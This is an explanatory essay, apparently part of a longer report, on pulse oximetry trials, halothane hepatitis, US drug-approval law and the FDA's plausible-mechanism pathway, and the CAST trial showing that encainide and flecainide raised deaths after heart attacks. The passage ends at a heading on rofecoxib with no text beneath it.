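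In 1993, Moller and colleagues published a much stronger test from Denmark. They randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have pulse oximetry or go without it during the operation and in the recovery room. *A proposal to make the pulse oximetry as omnipresent as thermometry* reports that staff diagnosed low blood oxygen in 7.9% of patients with an oximeter and 0.4% of those without. Staff responded by giving more oxygen and changing other treatment. Signs that the heart muscle was short of blood appeared in 12 patients with oximetry and 26 without. Yet 10% of the oximetry group had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of the others, and the number of deaths in hospital was the same. In a questionnaire, 80% of the anaesthetists said they felt more secure with an oximeter.

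Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014), in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, searched for trials of pulse oximetry and found five, with 22,992 patients in all. They saw no evidence that oximetry changed patients' outcomes, though they thought it might help more in countries with poorer care.

The Danish trial is good evidence that oximetry does not greatly reduce ordinary complications, but it was too small to show an effect on deaths from anaesthesia. If anaesthesia kills one patient in 10,000, a group of about 10,400 would have about one such death, and preventing it could not be distinguished from chance. A trial would need about 940,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one death in 10,000 to one in 20,000. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* makes the same criticism of all the trials.

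Other evidence for monitors is weaker. Experts who reviewed American malpractice claims judged that oximetry combined with monitoring of carbon dioxide in the breath might have prevented many of the worst injuries. This is plausible, because the carbon dioxide reading shows within a few breaths if a breathing tube has gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe. But the experts already knew how each case had ended, which makes accidents look easier to prevent than they were. Monitors may also distract people. Islam and Auerbach cite a study of intensive care units in which an alarm went off every 37 minutes and 72% of the alarms led to no change in treatment.

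Over the same decades, anaesthetists also had longer training and safer drugs, and manufacturers improved their machines. *Improving patient safety in anesthesia* (2008) adds practice on simulators and systems for reporting errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *Deaths Related to Anesthesia in Developing Countries Remain High* reports 357 deaths per million in developed countries before 1970, 32 in the 1980s and 25 by 2000. This timing suggests that these or other changes had a large effect before the new standards could. Monitoring probably prevents some deaths from lack of oxygen, but nobody has been able to measure how many.

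### Halothane and the liver

Halothane reached hospitals in 1956. It was potent and, unlike ether, was not flammable. Two years later doctors recognised the first case of halothane hepatitis, in a 39-year-old woman, according to *Halothane*. Reports of fatal liver failure after surgery followed, but doctors could not tell from them whether the drug was to blame, because infection, shock and blood transfusions can also damage a surgical patient's liver. Nor could they detect the illness by monitoring patients during the operation, because it appears days later.

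The National Halothane Study, published in 1966, covered about 850,000 anaesthetics given at 34 American hospitals between 1959 and 1962. It found that 82 patients, about one in 10,000, had died with massive liver destruction. Other causes could explain all but nine of these deaths, and seven of those nine patients had received halothane. About 250,000 patients in the study were given the drug, so this was roughly one unexplained death in 36,000. By the rule of three, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients on halothane to have a 95% chance of including even one such death. The death rate from all causes was no higher with halothane than with the other anaesthetics overall, and hospitals continued to use it.

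Researchers later worked out how halothane probably injures the liver. The liver converts part of each dose into a compound that attaches to liver proteins, and in a few people the immune system then attacks the altered proteins. *Chemical- and Drug-Induced Allergic, Inflammatory, and Autoimmune Diseases Via Haptenation* describes antibodies to these proteins in patients' blood, and gives a risk of about one in 10,000 exposures among adults who receive halothane repeatedly. An immune reaction would explain why repeated exposure is more dangerous. The liver breaks down much less of the newer inhaled anaesthetics, such as isoflurane and sevoflurane, and they carry a lower risk. Scientists now understand how halothane injures the liver better than they understand how it makes people unconscious.

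### Supervision in place of an explanation

Anaesthetists can manage without a theory of consciousness because they adjust the dose to each patient. They start from tests on earlier patients, which showed that a concentration about 30% above the MAC keeps roughly 95% of people still. If blood pressure falls, the anaesthetist can turn down the vapour, and a monitor shows how much of it remains in the patient's breath. Once the supply stops, the patient breathes the drug out and usually wakes within minutes. Antidotes exist for most muscle relaxants and for opioid painkillers. Gottschalk and colleagues report that a little over one patient in a thousand still becomes aware during surgery.

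Anaesthesia is also safer because its most common dangers are well understood. Anaesthetists know why an unconscious patient may stop breathing and how to respond. A healthy adult who has breathed pure oxygen beforehand can usually go several minutes without a breath before the brain is at risk, and a trained person in the room can start ventilating by hand within seconds. A Dutch study described by Gottschalk and colleagues compared 807 patients who died within a day of surgery with 883 others. The odds of death were 54% lower where an anaesthetist was directly available, and 56% lower where the same one stayed for the whole operation. These figures probably overstate the effect, because hospitals with more staff may be better in other ways.

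Supervision protects patients less well when the harm is sudden and hard to undo. Of the 30 Australian deaths that reviewers blamed entirely on anaesthesia, 15 followed the inhalation of stomach contents and nine were due to severe allergic reactions. In the three inhalation cases for which ANZCA had details, the patients had fasted and staff had treated them immediately and well, but they died one to two days after their operations.

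The drugs are also much less safe where hospitals cannot provide this care. Becker's Hospital Review puts the death rate from anaesthesia in developing countries at 141 per million in 2000, more than five times the rate in developed countries. Some of that gap must exist because patients reach hospital later and sicker, but many of these hospitals also lack trained anaesthetists, working monitors or a reliable oxygen supply.

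## US drug approval: proof by trial instead of by mechanism

A person who takes a new tablet at home isn't monitored the way an anaesthetist monitors a patient during surgery, so most of the evidence about the tablet has to exist before it goes on sale. In the United States, a company must submit this evidence, mainly trial results, to the FDA and may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. Congress built this system in two steps, each after a disaster.

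### How the law came to rest on trials

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that could cure bacterial infections. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell it as a liquid, and its chief chemist found that it dissolved well in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people who took it died, many of them children, and most of the deaths were from kidney failure. No law required safety tests, so the FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

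The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, they could sell it. *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development* (Andrade, Bento and colleagues, 2016) lists the principles for testing that investigators proposed after the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937. Before anyone takes a new substance, its makers should know its composition and purity, give repeated doses to several animal species, examine the animals' organs (especially the liver and kidneys), and find out how the body absorbs and excretes it. The principles do not require them to know how it produces its benefit. Feeding the elixir to a few rats would have revealed the danger, although nobody could then have explained how its solvent destroys the kidneys.

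The second disaster was thalidomide, which the West German company Grünenthal began to sell as a sedative in 1957. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently linked it to babies born with shortened or missing limbs. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had repeatedly turned down the application to sell it in the US as incomplete. She thought the safety data were poor, and then read a report of nerve damage in long-term users, but she was not expecting birth defects.

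Routine animal tests would probably have missed thalidomide's danger, because the drug does little harm to rat and mouse embryos, though it deforms those of rabbits and monkeys. Researchers did not identify the protein the drug attaches to until 2010.

Thalidomide was a safety failure, but the most important change that followed concerned effectiveness. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug prices and had heard evidence that companies charged high prices for drugs of doubtful value. His bill was close to failing when the thalidomide story reached American newspapers. In October 1962, Congress passed amendments that required companies to prove that a drug worked and no longer let them sell it just because the FDA had not objected.

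The FDA also had to re-examine the drugs it had allowed since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged nearly a third of them ineffective (1,051 of 3,443 products). Some of these may have had small benefits that nobody had measured properly, but doctors had prescribed them for years without noticing that the evidence was missing.

### What the law requires

*Rare Disease in Focus at FDA* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, summarises what a company must show to get a drug approved. The drug must be safe under the conditions of use on its proposed label, and the manufacturing methods must preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. There must also be "substantial evidence" that the drug will have the effect the label claims.

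The 1962 law defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including studies in people, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The law does not require a known mechanism. FDA rules call for the label to describe how the drug works, but a company that doesn't know can say so, as the maker of dronedarone did.

"Well-controlled" means that the study allows a valid comparison. The comparison group may take a placebo, another dose, an established treatment or nothing. The rules also permit a comparison with past patients, but usually only in special circumstances, such as when a disease has high and predictable mortality or a drug's effect is self-evident. The rules give general anaesthetics as an example of the second case, since a patient's loss of consciousness is obvious without a placebo group.

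### From animals to phase III

A company first tests a compound in cells and animals, normally including one rodent and one other species. It may not yet know what the compound acts on, which is called its target. Andrade and colleagues explain that some researchers screen substances for a useful effect and look for the target afterwards, and that knowing the target is not strictly necessary early in development. The company then sends the FDA its results and a plan for the first human trial, which may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects.

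The number of people exposed then rises in steps. The success rates in this table come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, and cover 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | Typical number of people | Typical length | Main purpose | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100, often healthy | Several months | Find tolerable doses | 52% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to two years | Look for benefit and choose a dose | 29% |
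| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients | One to four years | Measure benefit and common harms | 58% |
| FDA review | None | Six to ten months, plus time for initial checks | Decide on approval | 91% |

Of 100 drugs that enter phase I, about 52 reach phase II, 15 reach phase III and eight win approval. The success rate in phase III is slightly better than the one in two that London cited. Not all of the other 92 were bad drugs, because companies also drop projects to save money. The path from discovery to pharmacy takes 10 to 15 years, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*.

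A trial in London in 2006 showed why the first step has to be so small. The German company TeGenero had developed TGN1412, an antibody that activates white blood cells called T cells by binding to CD28, a receptor on their surface. The company hoped it would mainly stimulate the T cells that restrain the immune system, which might help people with rheumatoid arthritis or leukaemia. Macaques had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for a month. The first human dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that.

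On 13 March, at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. Staff started a new infusion about every ten minutes, so all six had the drug in their blood before the first felt ill. Within about 90 minutes they had headaches, fever and falling blood pressure. T cells throughout their bodies were releasing cytokines, the chemical signals that drive inflammation, and within a day the men's lungs and kidneys were failing. All six survived with intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

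Macaques had seemed a good choice because their CD28 receptor is nearly identical to the human one. British government scientists later found that the two species differ in which cells carry it. In humans, the T cells that remember past infections have CD28 and can release large amounts of cytokines when activated. In macaques, those cells lose the receptor as they mature, so the antibody had much less to act on. TeGenero would therefore have found the same reassuring result however many macaques it tested.

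Regulators had seen the animal data and allowed the trial. The British government afterwards appointed an expert group, which recommended giving a new drug of this kind to one person first and waiting before treating the next. If the unit had done this, it would probably have harmed one man instead of six. Years later another company tested the same antibody in volunteers, starting at about a thousandth of the London dose, and saw no such reaction.

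### Where mechanism still counts

The expert group also changed how companies choose a first dose. TeGenero had divided the highest dose that did not harm animals by a safety margin. A simple calculation from how tightly the antibody binds and how many receptors a person has would have shown that the resulting dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, was enough to occupy about 90% of those receptors. For risky drugs, companies now also estimate the lowest dose likely to have any effect in humans, and start near it. A few facts about how a drug binds to its target can show that a dose is not small, even without a full explanation of how the drug works.

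Investigators also use mechanisms to decide which harms to look for. Some drugs block a potassium channel that heart cells use to reset themselves between beats, which can cause a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Terfenadine, a popular hay fever drug, could cause this disturbance in people who took it with certain other medicines, and it left the American market in the late 1990s. The disturbance is so rare that a trial of 3,000 people might easily miss it. Regulators therefore expect companies to test most new drugs on the channel and to check volunteers' heart traces for early signs of the disturbance.

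The third use of mechanistic evidence is to judge whether a drug works. For decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials. By the usual standard, a useless drug has about a one in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in a single trial, and about a one in 1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in both of two independent trials. Since 1997 the law has allowed the agency to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", which may include a well-understood mechanism. More than a third of the new uses the agency approved between 2005 and 2012 were based on a single main trial.

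The protection the second trial adds depends on how many of the drugs being tested work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter trials that detect a real benefit 90% of the time.

| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Effective drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | One | 90 | About 22 | 20% |
| 100 of 1,000 | Two | 81 | Fewer than 1 | Under 1% |
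| 500 of 1,000 | One | 450 | About 12 | Under 3% |

A mechanism can partly replace a second trial if drugs with that kind of support succeed much more often than others. More than half of drugs in phase III succeed, so the average one may already be in the position of the last row, but success rates vary widely. For two decades, almost every Alzheimer's candidate failed, although each had a rationale. The Petrie-Flom Center's article uses a hypothetical Alzheimer's drug as its example of a product that needs a real trial, because the drug's mechanism "may look convincing in a model" without ever having altered the disease in a person.

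This matters more now that the agency's leaders want to rely on single trials more often. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), they signalled in February 2026 that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default, even for common diseases. In June, the agency issued a revised draft of its guidance on the subject, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

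### Treatments made for very few patients

For some patients even one ordinary trial is impossible. KJ Muldoon was born in Philadelphia in 2024 with carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1 deficiency. Mutations in a single gene had left his liver without a working enzyme for removing ammonia, which can destroy an infant's brain. His doctors made a treatment specifically for one of those mutations. It used a strand of RNA to find the mutation and an editing protein to change one letter of his DNA. Tiny fatty particles carried both to his liver.

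According to OTS's *FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026), KJ was by then on the list for a liver transplant, and the FDA cleared the experiment after only one week of review. He received three doses between February and April 2025. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine to control his ammonia. Probably few other living children, if any, have the same mutation.

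In November 2025 Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then two of the FDA's leaders, proposed a route to approval for such treatments in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. AABB's *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies* (2025) reports that they used KJ's case as their illustration. The agency published draft guidance the following February. Becaris Publishing's *FDA proposes plausible mechanism framework to support approval of individualized therapies* lists its five elements:

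1. Doctors have identified a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality that causes the disease.
2. The treatment acts on that abnormality or on the harmful process closest to it.
3. The course of the disease in untreated people is well known.
4. The developer can confirm that the treatment reached and changed its target.
5. Patients improve, or their disease takes a better course.

The fourth requirement can be hard to meet. KJ's doctors judged a liver biopsy too dangerous, so they had no direct proof that the editing had worked in him. Mondaq's *FDA leadership outlines plausible mechanism pathway for bespoke therapies* explains that the FDA may accept evidence from animals, from laboratory systems or from only some of the patients.

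The FDA maintains that the legal standard is the same as for any other drug, but a different kind of evidence can meet it. Ropes & Gray explain that the first trial in humans, normally a small test of safety, would become the main evidence for approval. Developers must justify not running a randomised trial. If the disease follows a predictable enough course without treatment, they may compare each patient's condition before and after treatment.

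Predictability determines how much the results from a few patients can prove. If only one in ten untreated children survives to a certain age, the chance that five out of five would survive without an effective treatment is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If half of untreated patients improve, five out of five would improve by chance one time in 32, which is weak evidence.

Five patients provide very little evidence about safety, even when the disease is predictable. If none of them suffers a particular harm, the 95% upper limit on its rate is still 45% (calculated exactly, because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few people). Gene editors may also change DNA in the wrong place, and a resulting cancer could take years to appear. In 2026, the FDA issued separate draft guidance on testing the safety of genome editing. This uncertainty may well be worth accepting for a child who would otherwise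 die.

Mechanism matters most when developers want to treat people with mutations that no trial has covered. The Scientist's *FDA proposes speedy plausible mechanism framework for rare disease drug development* describes how a developer could keep the same editing technology and change only the guide RNA, the part that finds the faulty place. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Gene editing takes centre stage in FDA's new rare disease approval pathway* reports that an approval could then cover patients whose mutations the trial did not include. Their doctors would infer from the shared mechanism that the editor will work. That inference is reasonable, but a new guide RNA may lead the editor to different wrong places in the DNA, so each version needs its own safety checks.

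The approach is too new to judge by its results. KJ's treatment came before it, and in February 2026 the guidance was a draft that did not bind the FDA or companies. BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* names Aurora as one company that set out to use the framework. *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) reports that in late October the agency proposed an approval framework for therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease.

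Most critics accept the idea for extremely rare conditions but worry about how far it will spread. *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (Fernandez Lynch and Joffe, 2026) supports the aim but points out that officials have contradicted the limits in the draft. Prasad and Makary wrote that the pathway would also be open to common diseases with unmet need, and Tracy Beth Høeg, a senior FDA official, said the agency would not restrict it to ultra-rare ones. This is the most serious objection, because the main reasons for trusting mechanism in KJ's case would be absent for a common disease, which usually has several causes, a variable course and enough patients for a randomised trial.

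Patient groups have nearly the opposite worry. NORD, which represents people with rare diseases, doubts the FDA will really accept comparisons with untreated patients, according to RAPS's *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism program*. Ropes & Gray describe several recent cases where the agency refused such evidence and asked for randomised trials. NORD also wanted to know whether treatments for non-genetic diseases would qualify, Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA's plausible mechanism framework may exclude patients it aims to help* reports.

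### What the system needs besides trials

A trial result applies only to the product that people took, so companies must keep making the same thing. They need the FDA's permission before any major change to how they manufacture a drug, and inspectors visit their factories. In 2007 and 2008, a cheap substitute contaminated heparin supplies from China. Heparin is an old and well-tested blood thinner, and the substitute was chemically so similar that it passed the standard purity tests. The FDA received reports of about 80 deaths that might have been connected, and no one could have predicted them from heparin's trials. Manufacturing matters even more for treatments like KJ's, because so few patients receive them that a bad batch is harder to detect. Ropes & Gray note that the agency regards well-defined and validated production as critical for these treatments.

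The regulator also has to see all the results. Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about them. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials in its files positive. But 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, because companies had left many failures unpublished and presented others as successes.

Companies pay for all this because they cannot sell without approval. Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describe drug regulation as a combination of minimum experiments and a possible state veto. Some harms emerge only after approval, when many more people take a drug, as happened with the painkiller rofecoxib. The FDA can therefore withdraw a drug if new evidence shows that it is unsafe or doesn't work, though the process can be slow. In 2011 the agency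 approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, based on one trial of 463 women. In 2019 a second trial, of about 1,700 women, found no benefit. The manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and doctors could keep prescribing Makena until April 2023.

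## Encainide and flecainide: a convincing mechanism and a trial that refuted it

A well-run trial can still measure the wrong thing. In the mid-1980s the FDA approved flecainide and encainide, two drugs for abnormal heart rhythms, because trials had shown they suppress abnormal beats. Doctors then prescribed them to many people who had survived a heart attack, expecting fewer sudden deaths. When investigators counted deaths in a later trial, they found more than twice as many among patients on the drugs as among those on a placebo.

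### Why doctors expected the drugs to save lives

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle, and afterwards the heart often produces premature beats, in which a lower chamber contracts before it has filled. Many patients don't notice them. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within a year, about half of them suddenly. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that more frequent premature beats were associated with a fourfold higher death rate. A premature beat at the wrong moment can trigger ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping and causes many sudden deaths.

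*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* traces flecainide to a project that began in 1966 as a search for a new anaesthetic. Like encainide, it blocks the channels that let sodium into heart cells, which slows the electrical signal that makes them contract. Both drugs removed most premature beats, and patients tolerated them better than older drugs. Because premature beats predict sudden death, doctors concluded that the drugs should prevent it.

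Both premises were true, but the conclusion didn't follow. Premature beats might be only a sign of the damage that kills, in which case removing them would leave the damage in place. There was also some evidence against the theory, because a 1983 systematic review found no sign that such drugs reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* (2011). Supporters could reply that most of the earlier trials were small, had not selected patients with frequent premature beats, and might have used the wrong drugs or doses.

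### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that investigators use in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Here the surrogate was the number of premature beats, and the outcome was death. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, says trials with surrogate endpoints are easier, faster and cheaper because they typically need fewer patients. A portable heart recorder can show within days whether a drug suppresses premature beats, so a pilot study needed only 500 patients to compare four drugs with a placebo. To test whether the drugs prevented sudden deaths, investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients and follow them for three years.

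A surrogate is reliable only if it captures the drug's whole effect on the outcome. Blood pressure is a fairly good surrogate for stroke because trials of several kinds of drug have shown that lowering it prevents strokes, but nobody had comparable evidence for premature beats.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarises the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how the FDA came to accept the surrogate anyway. The agency and the drug companies organised a conference to decide whether trials should count deaths or premature beats. Most speakers favoured the cheaper option, and the cardiologist who led the expert panel had financial support from several companies. Some FDA staff acknowledged that suppressing premature beats did not guarantee a benefit. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory that premature beats set off sudden death,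 had written that doctors needed to suppress them "in only a minority of patients".

The FDA approved encainide and flecainide for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes how the drugs also became popular for harmless premature beats. In their advertisements, the companies played down the risk that the drugs could make a patient's rhythm worse. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them.

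### The trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in June 1987. Some prominent cardiologists had objected to the placebo group. *Assumptions and the CAST trial*, a post on CHI Health's hospital blog, reports that they considered it malpractice to withhold the drugs from heart attack patients with frequent premature beats. Their objection assumed that the drugs saved lives, but no one knew whether they did, and the trial was meant to find out.

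Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. They had at least six premature beats an hour, with few or no symptoms, and their hearts pumped less strongly than normal. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine, the last of which was not yet on the American market. They kept only patients who tolerated a drug and whose premature beats fell by at least 80%. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this run-in period, and 1,727 of them (75%) had responded well enough to continue, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators then randomly assigned each patient to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo. The run-in made the trial a very favourable test of the theory, because a drug had already suppressed the premature beats of everyone in the comparison.

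The final comparison of encainide and flecainide with placebo covered 1,498 patients, followed for ten months on average. DeMets and Friedman give these counts, which include eight people whom doctors revived after a cardiac arrest, seven of them on the drugs:

| Event | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiac arrest from abnormal rhythm | 43 | 16 |
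| Death or cardiac arrest from other heart trouble | 17 | 5 |
| Death from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The relative risk is the rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the placebo group:

(63/755) ÷ (26/743) = 8.3% ÷ 3.5% ≈ 2.4.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 3.7, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. There was about one extra death or cardiac arrest for every 21 patients treated. Summaries of the trial often describe all 89 events as deaths, but eight of those people were revived. There were 56 deaths on the drugs and 25 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.2.

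The original plan was to test only whether the drugs helped. Before the trial began, an independent monitoring board asked for a stricter test of benefit and added a warning threshold for harm. In September 1988 the board saw 19 sudden deaths in one group and three in the other, with the groups identified only by codes. It decided not to find out which group was which, because these deaths were only about 5% of the sudden deaths it expected by the end of the trial. Late reports from the hospitals narrowed the gap for that period to 22 deaths against ten. But the difference grew as the trial continued, and in April 1989 the board recommended stopping both drugs.

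Without a placebo group, doctors could easily have missed the danger. At one year 90% of the patients on the drugs were alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), and a death rate of 10% was within the range doctors expected after a heart attack. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports an unusually low one-year death rate of 3.9% among the placebo patients. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so these milder problems gave doctors no warning either.

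The run-in may also have hidden some of the harm. Every patient in it took a drug, so nobody could tell whether the deaths during those weeks were due to treatment. When the trial continued with moricizine alone, the investigators added a placebo group to the first two weeks. In those weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in 1991.

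### What went wrong in the heart

The leading explanation is that the drugs made it easier for electrical signals to circle through damaged muscle. Normally each signal spreads through the heart once and dies out, because the cells behind it need time to recover before they can fire again. In tissue that is scarred or short of blood, signals travel slowly and unevenly, and a drug that blocks sodium channels slows them further. A premature signal may then find one path blocked, travel slowly along another, and return after the first cells have recovered. It can keep circling, driving the heart so fast that it stops pumping properly. This could happen even if the drug had removed most premature beats, since one badly timed beat is enough to start it.

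*Proarrhythmic response to sodium channel blockade* (Starmer, Lastra and colleagues, 1991) used a computer model to examine how such circling rhythms could arise. *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Packer, Munger and colleagues, 1997) reports that in studies of animals that had had a heart attack, flecainide consistently made abnormal rhythms easier to start. But those rhythms were relatively stable, so the animal studies did not fully reproduce the sudden deaths.

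The trial's results suggest that a shortage of blood to the heart was part of the cause. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs raised the risk of death 8.7-fold in patients whose heart attack had left no Q wave, a lasting mark on the heart tracing, but only 1.7-fold in the others. Heart attacks that leave no Q wave often leave more living muscle that can run short of blood again. Like the star signs in ISIS-2, this is a comparison of subgroups and could be partly due to chance, but it has a better rationale. New heart attacks were also about equally common on the drugs and on placebo, but more often fatal on the drugs. The explanation is plausible, though researchers pieced it together only after they knew the result.

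### How many people died

Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* estimated that drugs of this kind killed more than 50,000 people in two years. *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year in the US and adds that the drugs killed more Americans every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. That comparison seems exaggerated, since about 47,000 Americans died in combat there, nearly twice Moore's estimate when averaged per year.

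A rough calculation gives a lower number of deaths for encainide and flecainide. In the trial, the drugs killed about four more patients in every hundred over ten months, or about five over a year. If all 200,000 users had faced the same added risk, about 10,000 a year would have died. But many of them had not had a heart attack, so the real number was probably smaller.

Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide*, looked for the deaths in national statistics. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988 and 103 in 1990. The rate did not rise above the trend when the drugs came into use, or drop below it when sales fell by 75% after the trial. The paper rules out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year, which is strong evidence against the largest estimates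 if they refer to the new drugs. It is weaker evidence about the whole family of drugs. Total sales had been falling slightly before the trial, so the new drugs were replacing older ones, and if the older ones were also killing people, the switch might not have changed the death rate much. All these figures are consistent with a few thousand deaths a year or with far fewer.

### When to trust a mechanism

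Radical mastectomy and London's other examples also had a persuasive theory behind them. The heart drugs are more troubling because doctors had confirmed the intermediate step in every patient before the comparison began. Their account of what was happening inside the heart was true, but it left out another effect of the drugs.

The drugs had also passed a black-box test, a randomised, placebo-controlled pilot study that found no major toxicity. A study ten times larger that still counted premature beats would only have made doctors more confident. Trials had already shown that beta-blockers, which dampen the effect of adrenaline on the heart, help people live longer after a heart attack. Maloney notes that this benefit seemed unrelated to premature beats. A doctor who chose drugs by how well they suppressed premature beats would have preferred encainide and flecainide to beta-blockers.

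Philosophers of medicine disagree about how far a good trial needs support from a mechanism. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that, to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally need to show both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated, even after allowing for other factors that could explain the link, and that some mechanism connects them and accounts for the correlation. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, stresses that researchers need to establish only that a mechanism exists, not how it works in detail. On this view, doctors could know that aspirin relieved headaches long before Vane explained how.

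Williamson illustrates the thesis with mobile phones. A large international study found that certain cancers were more common among the heaviest users, and a Swedish study had similar results. But the International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the evidence for a mechanism to be weak, considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, and did not treat the causal link as established. Illari (2016) argues that evidence of a mechanism and outcome data make up for each other's main weakness. Evidence of a mechanism makes it less likely that a correlation comes from some unknown common cause. Outcome data can show when other mechanisms hide or cancel the expected effect, as probably happened with encainide and flecainide.

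Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, replies that good trials are often enough on their own. Doctors accepted general anaesthesia without a settled mechanism, and they gave up the heart rhythm drugs when a trial contradicted the mechanism behind them. Requiring a mechanism can also lead to deaths. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis showed that disinfecting doctors' hands reduced deaths from childbed fever, but his colleagues resisted, arguably because there was not yet a germ theory to explain it. Howick also attacks the weaker version of the thesis, arguing that if a trial can itself show that a mechanism exists, asking for one as well adds nothing.

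This last objection seems right for a large, well-run randomised trial, because random assignment already deals with common causes. The thesis is more useful for observational studies, such as those of mobile phones, and for results that would be almost impossible to explain. One trial randomly assigned some former hospital patients to have prayers said for them, years after their illness, and found that their fevers and hospital stays had been shorter. Howick points out that the trial was weak anyway, since the prayers made no significant difference to deaths and its author may have picked favourable results from many measurements. But most readers would look for such flaws only because they find it absurd that a prayer could change the past.

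Howick is willing to rely on a mechanism if researchers have identified the whole chain from treatment to outcome, know how each link responds to the treatment, and allow for the chain's complexity and for chance. For example, large goitres (swellings of the thyroid gland) can press on the windpipe. Radiotherapy shrinks them, trials have shown it is generally safe, and a wider windpipe makes breathing easier. Howick argues that this was enough to expect a benefit, and a later trial found one. The case for the heart drugs did not meet this standard, because nobody had established what they would do to damaged heart muscle that ran short of blood.

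Mechanisms also help doctors decide how far a trial's result applies. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for some rhythm disturbances that start in the upper chambers, if the heart is otherwise healthy. After CAST, guidelines warned against it in almost anyone with structural heart disease, including people with thickened heart muscle who had never had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that this warning went well beyond the evidence, because the trial included only heart attack survivors. If the deaths depended on scars and poor blood supply, some people with other structural heart disease may be able to take the drug safely. But this is also an inference from a plausible mechanism, and the best way to check it would be a trial that counts deaths.

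## Rofecoxib: a harm that became clear only after approval

CAST revealed the danger of encainide and flecainide in under two years because it had a placebo group and counted deaths. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx, never had a trial designed mainly to measure its effect on the heart. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it caused heart attacks and strokes. By then doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million people (Kravitz, 2006, *Author's Reply*).

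### A painkiller designed to spare the stomach

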